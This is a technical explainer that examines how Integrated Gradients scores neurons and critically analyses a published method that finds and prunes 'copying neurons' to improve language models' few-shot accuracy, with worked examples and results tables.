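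This follows from another property of IG, linearity, which means that a neuron's score for the difference between two outputs is its score for the first minus its score for the second. Neuron A scores 0.10 for both "2" and "3", so its score for the difference is 0. Neuron B scores 0.06 for "2" and −0.06 for "3", so its score for the difference is 0.12. Ali and colleagues use a difference of this kind, the prediction shift, as their target.

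Arora and colleagues compare the answers by the difference between their logits, rather than the gap in probability. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. On that measure, B scores 0.39 and A scores −0.47, because "2" is 2.5 times as likely as "3" with A active but four times as likely without it. Both targets are reasonable, yet A looks neutral when the target is the probability gap and appears to suppress copying when it is the logit difference, although the model's behaviour is the same.

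### When the rest of the model compensates

In $\min(1, a + b)$, each neuron hides the other's importance because either one alone is enough to bring the output to 1. A component can also appear unimportant because other components change their behaviour after a researcher weakens it. This is called self-repair, and the backup heads and copy-suppression heads in earlier sections are examples. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) mentions two further causes of self-repair identified by earlier research, layer normalisation and "erasure" neurons. Erasure neurons normally counteract signals from earlier layers, and do so less when those signals weaken.

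A simplified two-dimensional residual stream shows how normalisation compensates for a removed neuron. The vector (6, 8) has length 10, so rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If a neuron supplies half of the 6, removing it leaves (3, 8), whose length is about 8.54. Rescaling then makes the first number about 0.35, whereas it would be 0.3 if the model still divided by 10. The first number therefore falls by about 0.25 instead of 0.3, because the shorter vector is divided by a smaller length, and this hides about a sixth of the neuron's contribution.

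Edin and colleagues describe another form of self-repair, which happens inside attention. For example, a head might split its attention equally between two positions that both carry the value 1, so its output is 1. If an experimenter blocks attention to one position, softmax moves all the weight to the other, and the output is still 1. The experimenter has to block both positions to see that the head was relying on them.

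A gradient is equally misleading in this case. Let $s_j$ be the attention weight on position $j$, and let $c_j$ be how strongly the output $z$ depends on that weight. The gradient with respect to the attention score $a_j$, before softmax, is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \left( c_j - \sum_k s_k c_k \right)$$

The sum is the average of $c$ over all positions, weighted by the current attention weights. If every position that receives much attention contributes equally, each $c_j$ equals the average and the gradient is zero. When Edin and colleagues tested the two largest attention scores in a vector, ablating both together often had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. They conclude that attention self-repair is common in language models and propose changes to the gradient calculation to correct for it.

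This could easily affect a neuron involved in copying. When two demonstrations in a vowel prompt both have the label "2", a head can copy the digit from either. If an early neuron helps the head find one "2", removing that neuron would shift attention to the other and leave the answer unchanged. Both ablation and IG on that neuron alone would then give a score close to zero.

The small effect that self-repair produces is the true effect of removing one component from the model. It becomes misleading when someone uses it to measure what the component does in the intact model, or to predict the effect of pruning many neurons at once.

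### Baselines and steps

The baseline determines which activation counts as the neuron doing nothing. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 2, and each unit of activation lowers the probability of the copied label by 0.1. On one prompt its activation is 0, and the model copies. With a baseline of zero, the neuron's activation equals the baseline, so its score is 0 whatever its gradient. With its average activation as the baseline, the score is $(0 - 2) \times (-0.1) = 0.2$, which is positive because the neuron's inactivity made copying more likely. A search that uses a baseline of zero will therefore miss every neuron that promotes copying by being inactive.

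The opposite distortion is also possible. If a neuron's activation is 5 on this prompt and 4 on almost all others, a zero baseline counts the whole 5 toward its score, while a baseline of its average activation counts only about 1. The score with the zero baseline may be large even though the neuron responds to nothing special about the prompt.

Arora and colleagues instead took the baseline from a second prompt when possible. To test subject-verb agreement, they compared "The parents", which takes "are", with "The parent", which takes "is". Only neurons whose activations differ between the two prompts can then get a nonzero score. Changing the label "2" to "7" in the vowel prompt would similarly pick out neurons that respond to which label appears. But a neuron that made the model more likely to repeat any label would score 0 if it was equally active on both prompts.

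For text inputs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend replacing each word's embedding with a vector of zeros. They acknowledge that this isn't a valid input but argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. That argument doesn't extend to neurons, so zero remains an arbitrary choice for them.

Coarse steps add a purely numerical error. In the first section's example of gradient saturation, removing a neuron lowered the probability of "2" from 0.998 to 0.5, so the neuron's exact IG score is 0.498. The Riemann sum above gives these estimates:

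| Steps | Estimated score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.49 |

A single step is gradient times activation. The estimates are too low because each step uses the gradient at its far end, where the curve is flatter. Taking the gradient at the midpoint of each step would give 0.498 with five steps, so the placement of the points can matter as much as their number. This error can change how neurons rank. A neuron with a constant gradient and a true effect of 0.4 would rank above this one if the calculation used five steps, but below it if the calculation used ten.

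Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Arora and colleagues used ten steps when they applied IG to Llama 3.1 8B. They cite a 2024 study by Makino and colleagues as evidence that IG is noisy on deep models and takes a lot of compute to calculate accurately. *ICE* (2026), which proposes a way to test explanations of model outputs, leaves IG out for language models with 7 billion or more parameters because of memory limits.

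### Two tests on demonstrations

Two studies from 2025 tested whether IG can identify which demonstrations a model relies on, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions. Both applied IG to the prompt instead of to neurons, so they provide only indirect evidence about using it to find copying neurons.

*Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning* (Datta, Wang and colleagues) examined biases in how models use demonstrations. It reports that IG reliably captured how individual demonstrations influenced the model's predictions. Later demonstrations generally received higher scores, which agrees with results from methods that don't use gradients.

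In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) designed prompts where one demonstration was crucial for identifying the rule. For example, "aa → aaaa" fits both adding two letters and doubling the letters, but "vvv → vvvvv" rules out doubling. If the model correctly answers "i → iii", a good attribution method should rank the "vvv" demonstration among the most important. They counted how often each method ranked this demonstration first and how often it ranked it in the top two. They included the second count because recognising the rule also requires comparing the crucial demonstration with another one.

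Ye and colleagues built five tasks of this kind and a sixth that only required looking up a value given earlier in the prompt. They trained versions of Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral with 2 to 27 billion parameters on the tasks, then tested the attribution methods only on questions that each model answered correctly. With ten demonstrations, picking one at random would find the crucial one 10% of the time, and picking two would find it 20% of the time.

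Removing one demonstration at a time generally worked best. Among the gradient-based methods, the simplest, which measures only the size of each token's gradient, tended to do best, and IG was the least accurate on all six tasks. Changing the baseline didn't solve this, although on Gemma 2 2B, IG consistently did better with a baseline of zeros than with one of padding tokens, which normally fill unused space.

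Ye and colleagues suggest that the path causes the problem. Scaling a single word such as "excellent" up from zero may pass through meanings like "okay" and "good", but halfway between a blank prompt and ten demonstrations, the model may not be doing the task the full prompt specifies, so the gradients there can reflect something other than that task. The same objection applies to conductance and IG-inputs, which follow the same sort of path. IG-activations avoids part of the problem by leaving the prompt intact, but it still puts the model into internal states it may never reach on real text.

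The comparison was also unequal, as the example of neurons A and B illustrates. Ye and colleagues used the difference between the correct answer and the answer under the rival rule as the target for their other attribution methods, but only the probability of the correct answer for IG. A demonstration that made both answers more likely, by showing that the output should be a string of letters, could therefore get a high IG score without helping to choose between the rules. IG's low ranking may be partly due to the choice of target.

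The model also doesn't always need the demonstration that settles the rule. Ye and colleagues removed that demonstration from a task where Gemma 2 2B had to pick either the letter in a given position or the odd one out. The model still answered 98% of questions correctly when position was the right rule, but only 0.5% when the odd one out was. By default, it chose by position. On about half of the questions, it therefore barely needed the crucial demonstration, and a low score for that demonstration could have been an accurate description of the model. This lowers the accuracy that any method can reach, so it doesn't explain why IG came last.

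Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies define success. Datta and colleagues ask whether a score reflects a demonstration's influence on the answer, while Ye and colleagues ask whether the highest score goes to the demonstration that identifies the rule. These can differ because a demonstration can influence the answer without being informative. In the previous section's dog and cat experiments, for example, each extra "cat" label could pull the model towards answering "cat" without teaching it anything about the animals. A high score for such a demonstration would be right by the standard of Datta and colleagues, but a mistake by that of Ye and colleagues if it outranked the crucial demonstration. A search for copying neurons is closer to the question Datta and colleagues ask, since copying is an influence of the labels that doesn't depend on the rule.

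The higher scores for later demonstrations could come from the models or from the attribution method, because attribution methods can have positional biases. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) measured such biases on three-sentence texts in two BERT-family models. They were generally small, but in BERT they were larger for IG and a variant of it. Ye and colleagues found that the accuracy of their methods varied with the position of the crucial demonstration, and that IG did better on the lookup task when that demonstration came near the end. The agreement with methods that don't use gradients suggests that at least part of the pattern Datta and colleagues found comes from the models.

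## How was Integrated Gradients changed to find copying neurons?

To find copying neurons, Ali and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients on prompts where a model had wrongly repeated a label. They kept the method's zero baseline but changed the target, so that a neuron's score depends on how it affects the labels compared with the correct answer. They also rescaled the scores before averaging them. The version published in 2026 describes six steps:

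1. Generate 400 two-shot vowel-counting prompts and set aside 100 of them for validation.
2. Run the model on the other 300 and keep the prompts on which it makes a copying error.
3. On each of these prompts, score the neurons in every layer using Integrated Gradients with 20 steps. The target is the absolute gap between each label's probability and the correct answer's.
4. Rescale the scores with min-max normalisation, which maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, then average each neuron's rescaled scores over the prompts.
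5. In one layer at a time, set the highest-scoring 1% of neurons to zero, then 2%, and so on up to 10%. Measure accuracy on the 100 validation prompts each time.
6. Choose the layer and percentage with the highest accuracy, and keep those neurons at zero for every other task.

The printed formulas are ambiguous at several of these steps. Taken literally, they can give low scores to neurons that cause copying and high scores to neurons that oppose it.

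### The vowel-counting prompts

The target includes the correct answer's probability, so the method needs prompts with known answers. Taking these from each task Ali and colleagues wanted to improve would have made the method less practical. They also wanted to find out whether the same neurons cause copying on different tasks. They therefore used a proxy task, vowel counting, which makes models copy and for which a program can generate any number of examples from a dictionary.

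The two labels always differ from the correct answer, so copying either one is always an error. This keeps copying that happens to give the right answer from being mistaken for harmful copying.

It also means a model can improve on the validation prompts just by avoiding the two labels. Guessing evenly among the eight possible answers (one to eight vowels) would be right 12.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing evenly among the remaining six. The search for the best layer selects for this improvement as much as for better counting.

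Ali and colleagues don't report how many of the 300 prompts produced copying errors. If copying errors made up the same share of all errors here as in their two-shot vowel-counting tests, at most about 113 prompts produced them for OPT 1.3B and 233 for OPT 350M. These maximums assume the models got every prompt wrong.

Some of those errors were probably accidental matches. The earlier estimate for Llama 3 8B implies that about 40% of the prompts used to score its neurons involved no copying.

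### What counts as a neuron

The method scores and removes units from one weight matrix in each layer. The matrix depends on the model family:

| Model family | Matrix | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT | `fc1` | computes the inputs to the MLP neurons |
| GPT-2 | `mlp.c_fc` | computes the inputs to the MLP neurons |
| Bloom | `mlp.dense_h_to_4h` | computes the inputs to the MLP neurons |
| Llama | `mlp.gate_proj` | computes the gates of the MLP neurons |
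| Mamba | `mixer.in_proj` | computes the inputs to the state-space block |

In Llama, each neuron's gate multiplies the rest of its output, so setting the gate's weights to zero switches the neuron off. Neurons in OPT, GPT-2 and Bloom also have a bias, a constant added to their input. Ali and colleagues mention setting only the weights to zero. If the bias is left in place, the neuron has the same activation on every token, which may not be zero.

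Mamba is a state-space model, which processes text by updating a running state instead of using attention. Some units in its input projection feed that state, so unlike MLP neurons in a transformer, they can help carry information from one position to another. A copying neuron in Mamba may therefore act more like an attention head.

It is also unclear whether the method scales a neuron's activation or its weight up from zero. Ali and colleagues use the same symbol for a neuron and its weight, and refer to its "original value computed by the model", which sounds like an activation. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (Ali, Katz and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with a different purpose, explicitly scales the weight.

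Scaling a weight, like pruning, changes the neuron at every position in the prompt. An activation has a separate value at each position, so a researcher could scale it only at the last arrow. A neuron that affects copying by changing how the model represents the first "2" would then score zero, even though pruning it could change the answer.

### The prediction shift

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the two labels and $q$ the probability of the correct answer. Ali and colleagues define the prediction shift as

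$$\Delta L = q - (p_1 + p_2)$$

It is negative when the labels together are more likely than the correct answer. Including $q$ is meant to separate copying from more general effects, as in the previous section's example of neurons A and B. But because there are two labels and one correct answer, a neuron that raised all three probabilities by 0.1 would still change $\Delta L$ by 0.1.

The scoring formula uses a different quantity. It compares each label with the correct answer separately, takes the absolute value of each gap, and adds the results:

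$$\text{IG}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{2} \frac{n_j}{20} \sum_{r=1}^{20} \left. \frac{\partial\, |p_i - q|}{\partial n} \right|_{n = \frac{r}{20} n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the neuron's normal value, and each gradient is taken at $r/20$ of that value. A neuron that raises all three probabilities equally now scores zero, because neither gap changes.

The 2024 preprint by Ali and colleagues treats this sum as equal to $|\Delta L|$, but the two can differ. Suppose the model gives "2" a probability of 0.5, the correct "3" a probability of 0.3 and "5" a probability of 0.1. Then $|\Delta L|$ is 0.3, while the two gaps add up to 0.4.

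A more serious problem appears if the probability of "3" changes while the labels' probabilities stay the same:

$$|0.5 - q| + |0.1 - q| = (0.5 - q) + (q - 0.1) = 0.4$$

This holds for every $q$ between 0.1 and 0.5. When the correct answer is less likely than one label and more likely than the other, its probability cancels out, and the target becomes the difference between the two labels' probabilities. The score then measures whether a neuron favours "2" over "5" rather than whether it favours the labels over the correct answer.

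The table compares two hypothetical neurons that both result in the probabilities above. The middle column gives the change in $p_1 + p_2 - q$, the prediction shift with its sign reversed.

| What the neuron does | Change in labels minus correct answer | Score from the printed formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowers "3" from 0.4 to 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Moves a probability of 0.1 from "5" to "2" | 0 | 0.2 |

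The neuron in the top row gets no credit even though it suppresses the correct answer. The other neuron gets a high score, although it doesn't affect the total probability of the labels. One could still call it a copying neuron because it helps select which label the model repeats, but removing it wouldn't make "3" more likely.

The formula works better when both labels are more likely than the correct answer, because the target is then $p_1 + p_2 - 2q$ and neurons that suppress the correct answer get credit. Ali and colleagues don't report how often each case occurred.

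The caption of a diagram in the preprint describes another target, the sum of the labels' probabilities without the correct answer. The 2026 version leaves out the diagram but keeps the sum of absolute gaps.

### What the absolute value does

The absolute value can also hide a neuron that causes a copying error by itself. Suppose that without the neuron, the model gives the label "2" a probability of 0.3 and the correct answer "3" a probability of 0.5. Activating the neuron swaps these probabilities, which changes the answer from right to wrong. The gap $p - q$ goes from −0.2 to +0.2, but its absolute value is 0.2 in both cases.

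Since a single neuron's exact score equals the effect of removing it, the two possible targets give these scores for this label:

$$\text{absolute: } |0.2| - |-0.2| = 0, \qquad \text{signed: } 0.2 - (-0.2) = 0.4$$

As the gap moves from −0.2 to +0.2 along the path from zero, its absolute value falls from 0.2 to 0 and then rises back to 0.2. The two halves cancel, so the neuron's absolute score is 0, while its signed score is 0.4. A neuron that moves the gap from −0.3 to +0.1 also has a signed score of 0.4, but its absolute score is −0.2, which wrongly suggests that it reduces copying.

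On a prompt where the model copies, the copied label is more likely than the correct answer. If it stays more likely along the whole path, the absolute value doesn't change that label's part of the score. The absolute value matters when removing the neuron would make the correct answer more likely than the copied label. Few of the thousands of neurons will have such a large effect, but those are the ones the search is meant to find.

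The problem could be more common if Ali and colleagues scaled all the neurons in a layer together. Their paper doesn't state whether they did. Their formula scales one neuron at a time, but GPT-2 Small has 3,072 MLP neurons in each of its 12 layers. With 100 prompts and 20 steps, scoring every neuron separately would take about 74 million gradient calculations, while scaling a layer at a time would take 24,000.

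Scaling an entire layer from zero is much more likely to change the answer partway along the path. Until the label becomes more likely than the correct answer, the absolute value reverses the sign of every neuron's gradient. A neuron that makes the label more likely relative to the correct answer therefore gets negative credit on the first part of the path and positive credit on the rest.

The absolute value also makes it essential to leave out prompts that the model answers correctly. On those prompts, the correct answer is more likely than either label, so the absolute gap is $q - p$. A neuron that helps the model answer correctly would widen this gap and get a positive score, making it a candidate for removal. Ali and colleagues write that they focus on prompts with copying errors, but also describe the average as covering all samples in the synthetic dataset. If the average included correctly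 answered prompts, it would raise the scores of some neurons that help the model follow the rule.

The paper doesn't explain why it uses an absolute value. One possible reason is that it defines the prediction shift as the correct answer minus the labels, which is negative on copied prompts. Subtracting in the other order would make the shift positive without these problems.

### What normalisation does

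Before averaging, Ali and colleagues apply min-max normalisation. The preprint doesn't specify which scores the minimum and maximum come from. The 2026 version takes them from the same neuron's scores on different prompts:

$$R_j = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{k} \frac{\text{IG}_{jk} - \min_{k'} \text{IG}_{jk'}}{\max_{k'} \text{IG}_{jk'} - \min_{k'} \text{IG}_{jk'}}$$

$\text{IG}_{jk}$ is neuron $j$'s score on prompt $k$, and $D$ is the set of prompts. The minimum and maximum are the same in every term of the sum, so this simplifies to

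$$R_j = \frac{\text{mean}_j - \min_j}{\max_j - \min_j}$$

$R_j$ measures where a neuron's average score lies between its lowest and highest scores, but not how large those scores are. Multiplying all of a neuron's scores by 1,000 or adding the same number to all of them leaves $R_j$ unchanged. $R_j$ is undefined for a neuron with the same score on every prompt, because the formula divides zero by zero.

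The table shows three invented neurons on four prompts. The last column instead normalises by the minimum and maximum across the three neurons within each prompt.

| Neuron's scores on four prompts | Plain average | Normalised across prompts | Normalised across neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002 | 0.00175 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1 |
| −0.50, −0.10, −0.10, −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.75 | 0 |

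The neuron with scores of 0.10 to 0.50 has by far the strongest effect towards copying. Its average score is more than 140 times that of the neuron with scores of 0.001 and 0.002, but normalising across prompts gives it half the other neuron's score. The neuron with negative scores ties for first place under this normalisation, even though it opposes copying on every prompt. Normalising across neurons instead puts the three in a sensible order.

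Normalising across prompts gives high scores to neurons that usually score close to their own maximum and occasionally far below it. Suppose a neuron has no effect on 99 prompts, scoring zero, and strongly opposes copying on one, scoring −0.3. Its normalised score is 0.99, so it would probably be among the first neurons pruned. A neuron that scores +0.3 on one prompt and zero on the other 99 has a normalised score of 0.01.

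Normalising across neurons gives each prompt's scores the same range, from 0 to 1. On some prompts, small changes inside the model have a large effect on the probabilities, and the shared range limits how much those prompts can dominate the average. But a single neuron with an extreme score compresses the differences among the others on that prompt.

Ali and colleagues say they normalise "across the samples", which fits the printed formula, but the phrase could also loosely mean normalising within each sample. They probably did not use one minimum and maximum for all neurons and prompts, because that would leave the ranking unchanged. The method would then prune the same neurons with or without normalisation, but in their experiments the two versions gave different accuracies.

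Ali and colleagues do not appear to have publicly released their code, which would show which formula they ran. Their paper links to other groups' benchmarks and datasets but not to code for the method, and its ACL Anthology page offers only a PDF and a checklist. The results could therefore come from the formulas as printed or from an implementation that avoids some of these problems.

### Choosing the layer and the pruning rate

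The scores only rank the neurons. To decide which to remove, Ali and colleagues tried each of ten pruning rates in each layer and kept the combination with the best validation accuracy:

| Chosen layer | Model | Share of the layer's neurons removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | GPT-2 Small | 5% |
| 0 | OPT 350M | 5% |
| 0 | Bloom 1.1B | 5% |
| 0 | Mamba 370M | 6% |
| 0 | Mamba 130M | 8% |
| 5 | OPT 125M | 5% |
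| 6 | GPT-2 Medium | 7% |
| 11 | Bloom 560M | 8% |
| 14 | OPT 1.3B | 7% |
| 19 | OPT 2.7B | 3% |

In GPT-2 Small, 5% of a layer is about 154 neurons, or 0.4% of all its MLP neurons. This fits the hypothesis that a small set of neurons causes copying, but it isn't strong evidence, because the search never removed more than a tenth of one layer. The paper doesn't report the chosen layer or rate for the Llama models.

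Half of the models did best with pruning in layer 0, presumably the first layer. This is surprising for the three transformers among them, because the first layer's MLP comes after only one set of attention heads. Its neurons therefore can't be acting on the output of an ordinary two-layer induction circuit.

They could still respond to labels that a first-layer head brings directly to the last position. They might also change the representations that later heads read at the positions of the words and digits. Either effect could influence copying, but so could a general change in how the model processes its input.

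The choice of layer is also uncertain because the validation set is small. For a model that answers 30% of the prompts correctly, the standard error with 100 prompts is nearly 5 percentage points. The search compares 120 combinations for GPT-2 Small and 320 for OPT 2.7B, so a combination could easily come first by luck. A lucky result on the validation prompts wouldn't by itself improve accuracy on other tasks, but it makes the chosen layer poor evidence of where copying happens.

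The search also selects for accuracy rather than for fewer copying errors, so it can choose a combination that improves vowel counting in some other way, even if copying still accounts for the same share of the model's mistakes.

### Testing the changes

To find out which parts of the method matter, Ali and colleagues tested three alternatives. One replaced the prediction shift with the probability of the model's most likely token, one left out normalisation, and one removed random neurons at the same rate as the best version of the full method. They used three models and two tasks (changing a letter to upper case and giving a word's antonym), with one to four demonstrations. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the 24 combinations and the average over all of them.

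| Model, task and shots | Unpruned | Full method | Maximum-probability target | No normalisation | Random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT 350M, upper case, 1 | 24 | 51 | 30 | 37 | 23 |
| GPT-2 Small, upper case, 1 | 24 | 53 | 37 | 45 | 34 |
| Bloom 560M, upper case, 1 | 76 | 81 | 77 | 78 | 76 |
| GPT-2 Small, antonyms, 2 | 10 | 29 | 29 | 21 | 12 |
| Bloom 560M, antonyms, 2 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 67 |
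| GPT-2 Small, upper case, 4 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of all 24 | 57 | 65 | 60 | 62 | 57 |

The full method matched or beat every alternative in all 24 combinations. It beat the maximum-probability target in 21 of them and the version without normalisation in 20. Random pruning had almost no effect on average, so it matters which neurons are removed.

The benefit varies a lot. When GPT-2 Small already answers every question correctly, no version can improve on it. On antonyms with two demonstrations, pruning didn't help Bloom 560M. In GPT-2 Small, the maximum-probability target worked as well as the full method on antonyms with two or four demonstrations. That last result is hard to reconcile with Ali and colleagues' conclusion that the prediction shift is essential.

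Random pruning also raised GPT-2 Small's one-shot accuracy on upper case from 24% to 34%, about a third of the full method's improvement. Some of the gain on this task may therefore come from pruning any neurons in the layer. Ali and colleagues don't report how many random sets they tried, so the increase from random pruning could also be due to chance.

The comparison between targets doesn't show that the improvement comes from subtracting the correct answer's probability. On a prompt with a copying error, the most likely token is the copied label, so the maximum-probability target includes neither the correct answer's probability nor the other label's. When the correct answer's probability lies between those of the two labels, the full method's target is the copied label's probability minus the other label's. Any benefit on those prompts would have to come from subtracting the other label's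 probability.

The normalisation results are also hard to interpret. Normalisation improved average accuracy by about 3 percentage points. If the method used the printed formula, it discarded the size and sign of the scores, and there is no obvious reason why that would help. If it normalised across neurons instead, the improvement is easier to understand, because no prompt could then dominate the average.

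Ali and colleagues don't state whether they repeated the search for the best layer and rate for each alternative. If they reused the settings chosen for the full method, the comparison favoured that method. A stronger test of the scores would run the same search with random neurons, since some of the improvement may come from finding a layer that tolerates pruning well. They also didn't test a signed gap or compare the two ways of normalising, so we can't tell from the experiments whether taking the absolute value did any harm.

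In the 2025 follow-up, Ali and colleagues tested pruning on different tasks. They used the model's highest logit as the target and took a plain average, with no prediction shift, absolute value or normalisation. They computed the scores from ten examples of the task they wanted to improve, then searched for which layer to prune and by how much. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, this raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat from 44.90% to 49.68%, while random pruning generally did not help.

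That version does not test for copying, so higher accuracy after removing high-scoring neurons is weak evidence that those neurons caused copying. Measuring how often the model repeats a label before and after removing them would be more direct evidence.

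## What happens when the copying neurons are removed?

Removing the copying neurons usually makes a model more accurate. Ali and colleagues compared pruned and unpruned versions of eight transformers, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters, on 18 tasks with one to four demonstrations. Accuracy rose in 415 of the 576 comparisons, stayed the same in 133 and fell by at most 4 percentage points in the other 28.

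The table gives accuracy in percent before and after pruning for a few tasks, including some of the best and worst results.

| Model and task | 1 shot | 2 shots | 3 shots | 4 shots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT 1.3B, letter to lower case | 1 → 13 | 24 → 83 | 76 → 98 | 94 → 100 |
| GPT-2 Small, next letter | 2 → 15 | 17 → 55 | 34 → 64 | 46 → 68 |
| OPT 2.7B, past tense | 20 → 32 | 49 → 65 | 61 → 73 | 68 → 75 |
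| GPT-2 Small, country to capital | 11 → 11 | 22 → 22 | 24 → 24 | 25 → 25 |
| OPT 350M, smallest number in a list | 30 → 29 | 41 → 39 | 40 → 38 | 44 → 41 |
| GPT-2 Medium, last item in a list | 66 → 62 | 78 → 75 | 82 → 82 | 83 → 80 |

The rise from 24% to 83% is the largest of the 576 changes, but pruning helped slightly more than adding one demonstration did. The unpruned OPT 1.3B reached 76% with a third demonstration and 94% with a fourth.

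The gain averages 4.8 points across all results, falling from 5.9 with one demonstration to 3.5 with four. The figures are averages of five runs, but Ali and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied, so changes of a point or two may be noise.

Ali and colleagues also tested Bloom 560M and OPT 350M with up to 64 demonstrations on the tasks that involve changing or relating words. Pruning helped throughout, but the benefit shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. They explain that models with more examples can learn the pattern instead of copying. More examples should reduce most other kinds of error too, so the shrinking benefit isn't evidence of copying in particular.

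### Where pruning helps and where it hurts

The results look different when one groups the tasks by where the answer comes from:

| Tasks | Average gain in points | Results that fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letters and words, such as upper case or plurals (8 tasks) | 7.7 | 1 of 256 |
| Picking an item from a list in the question (4 tasks) | 3.6 | 13 of 128 |
| Facts with many possible answers: a landmark's country, currencies, capitals (3 tasks) | 2.0 | 1 of 96 |
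| Facts with few possible answers: languages, religions, continents (3 tasks) | 1.2 | 13 of 96 |

Pruning the copying neurons helped little with either kind of fact. This is unsurprising, because a model that hasn't learned a country's capital won't produce it just by no longer copying capitals from the prompt.

All but two of the 28 losses are in tasks where copying from the prompt often gives the right answer. In the list tasks, the answer is always part of the question. When a task has few possible answers, the correct one is often among the demonstrations, and adding demonstrations makes this more likely. On the religion task, pruning raised Bloom 560M's score by 3 points when the prompt had one demonstration, but lowered it by 1 or 2 points when it had two or more.

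One would expect this pattern if pruning made models less likely to repeat anything from the prompt. But the evidence is only suggestive, because the losses are small, the grouping was not planned in advance, and accuracy on these tasks still rose on average.

The method also worked on Mamba, which has no attention heads. Ali and colleagues report in a 2024 preprint that Mamba 130M's one-shot accuracy rose from 9% to 73% on changing letters to upper case, and from 39% to 72% on picking the first item of a list. Its accuracy on antonyms didn't change.

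In two further tests, the answers could be several tokens long, although the search for copying neurons had used single digits. Removing the neurons raised Bloom 560M's accuracy with four demonstrations from 7% to 20% at naming the state where a national park lies, and from 11% to 15% at naming a country's currency in full.

### Do the pruned models copy less?

The most direct numerical evidence comes from Llama 3 8B on object counting. The table shows copying errors as a percentage of all errors:

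| | 1 shot | 2 shots | 3 shots | 4 shots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before pruning | 10 | 16 | 19 | 24 |
| After pruning | 4 | 10 | 12 | 15 |

After pruning, the share fell by more than a third at every number of shots. If every match were accidental and pruning only made the model better at counting, the share should have stayed about the same. Accidental matches could still account for most of the figures before pruning, as an earlier section explained.

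There are two reasons for caution. First, pruning might have changed which wrong numbers the model favours, for example from small ones to large ones, and so reduced accidental matches. Second, the error counts are small. BIG-Bench Hard has 250 object-counting questions, so if the model got half of them wrong, the one-shot result would be a fall from about 12 copying errors to 5.

Ali and colleagues also chart the errors of GPT-2 Small, Bloom 560M and OPT 1.3B on lower-casing, plurals and "-ing" forms, and report that pruning reduced both copying errors and total errors. They don't report the share of copying errors after pruning for vowel counting, the task they used to find the neurons. They don't report it after random pruning for any task either, so other damage to the same layer might also reduce copying.

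The evidence from film reviews is weaker. Ali and colleagues tested Llama 2 on two film-review datasets, SST-2 and SST-5, the second of which has five classes from "very negative" to "very positive". They report that pruning gave higher few-shot accuracy than leaving the model unpruned, weighting the demonstrations, or searching for a better instruction.

When the labels in the SST-2 prompts were balanced, pruning raised accuracy from 88.1% to 89.8% with two demonstrations, from 92.0% to 92.2% with four and from 92.4% to 92.6% with six. Pruning therefore did more than correct for a majority label, at least with two demonstrations. But the gain might have come from weakening a preference for one label word, like the preferences Guo and Yuan found.

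### Copying that a model needs

Quoting a document, reusing a name and looking something up in the prompt also require copying. If the pruned neurons were part of a general copying mechanism, removing them should make the model worse at all of these tasks.

*ICLEval* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that tests exact copying and rule learning separately. In one copying task, the model is given the first half of a random string that appeared earlier in the text and must produce the second half. In the other, it is given a list of keys and values, with many similar keys, and must produce the value for a particular key. The strings are random so that a model can't rely on knowledge from training. The rule-learning tasks cover formats, orderings, statistics and operations on lists.

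Ali and colleagues ran the benchmark on three Llama models. Of 18 scores, 17 rose after pruning and one stayed the same. The table shows the scores in percent, with the four types of rule learning averaged.

| Model | Completing a string | Looking up a key | Rule learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 7B | 87 → 91 | 33 → 38 | 47.8 → 52.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 89 → 90 | 45 → 47 | 50.3 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 57 → 59 | 87 → 89 | 71.8 → 73.5 |

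Pruning the neurons improved exact copying about as much as it improved rule learning, which would be unexpected if they were a general copying mechanism. The result fits better with a narrower hypothesis, that the neurons promote labels whether or not those labels match the question. Chen and colleagues found that models sometimes fail the lookup task by giving the value of a different key, and removing neurons that promote such values could reduce these errors.

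The improvements are also small in absolute terms. They amount to one to four more correct answers on the benchmark's 100 string-completion questions and about four to ten more on its 190 lookup questions.

All 18 scores for the unpruned models are identical to those Chen and colleagues published. Ali and colleagues may have reproduced them exactly, since the benchmark always takes the model's most likely token instead of sampling. If they instead took the scores from the earlier paper, small differences in software or prompt formatting could account for some of the gains.

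Ali and colleagues ran a larger test of retrieval with RULER, a benchmark for long prompts. They used the tasks that require a model to find one or more facts in prompts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The average score of Llama 3.1 Instruct was 98.4% before pruning and 98.2% after. The largest drop was at 128,000 tokens, from 92.6% to 92.1%.

### Side effects

Ali and colleagues checked whether removing the neurons caused general damage by measuring perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. It rose by less than 2% in nine of the ten models they tested, and by less than 0.01% in OPT 2.7B.

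This is also evidence about copying, since losing a general copying mechanism should have raised perplexity noticeably on text that repeats names and phrases.

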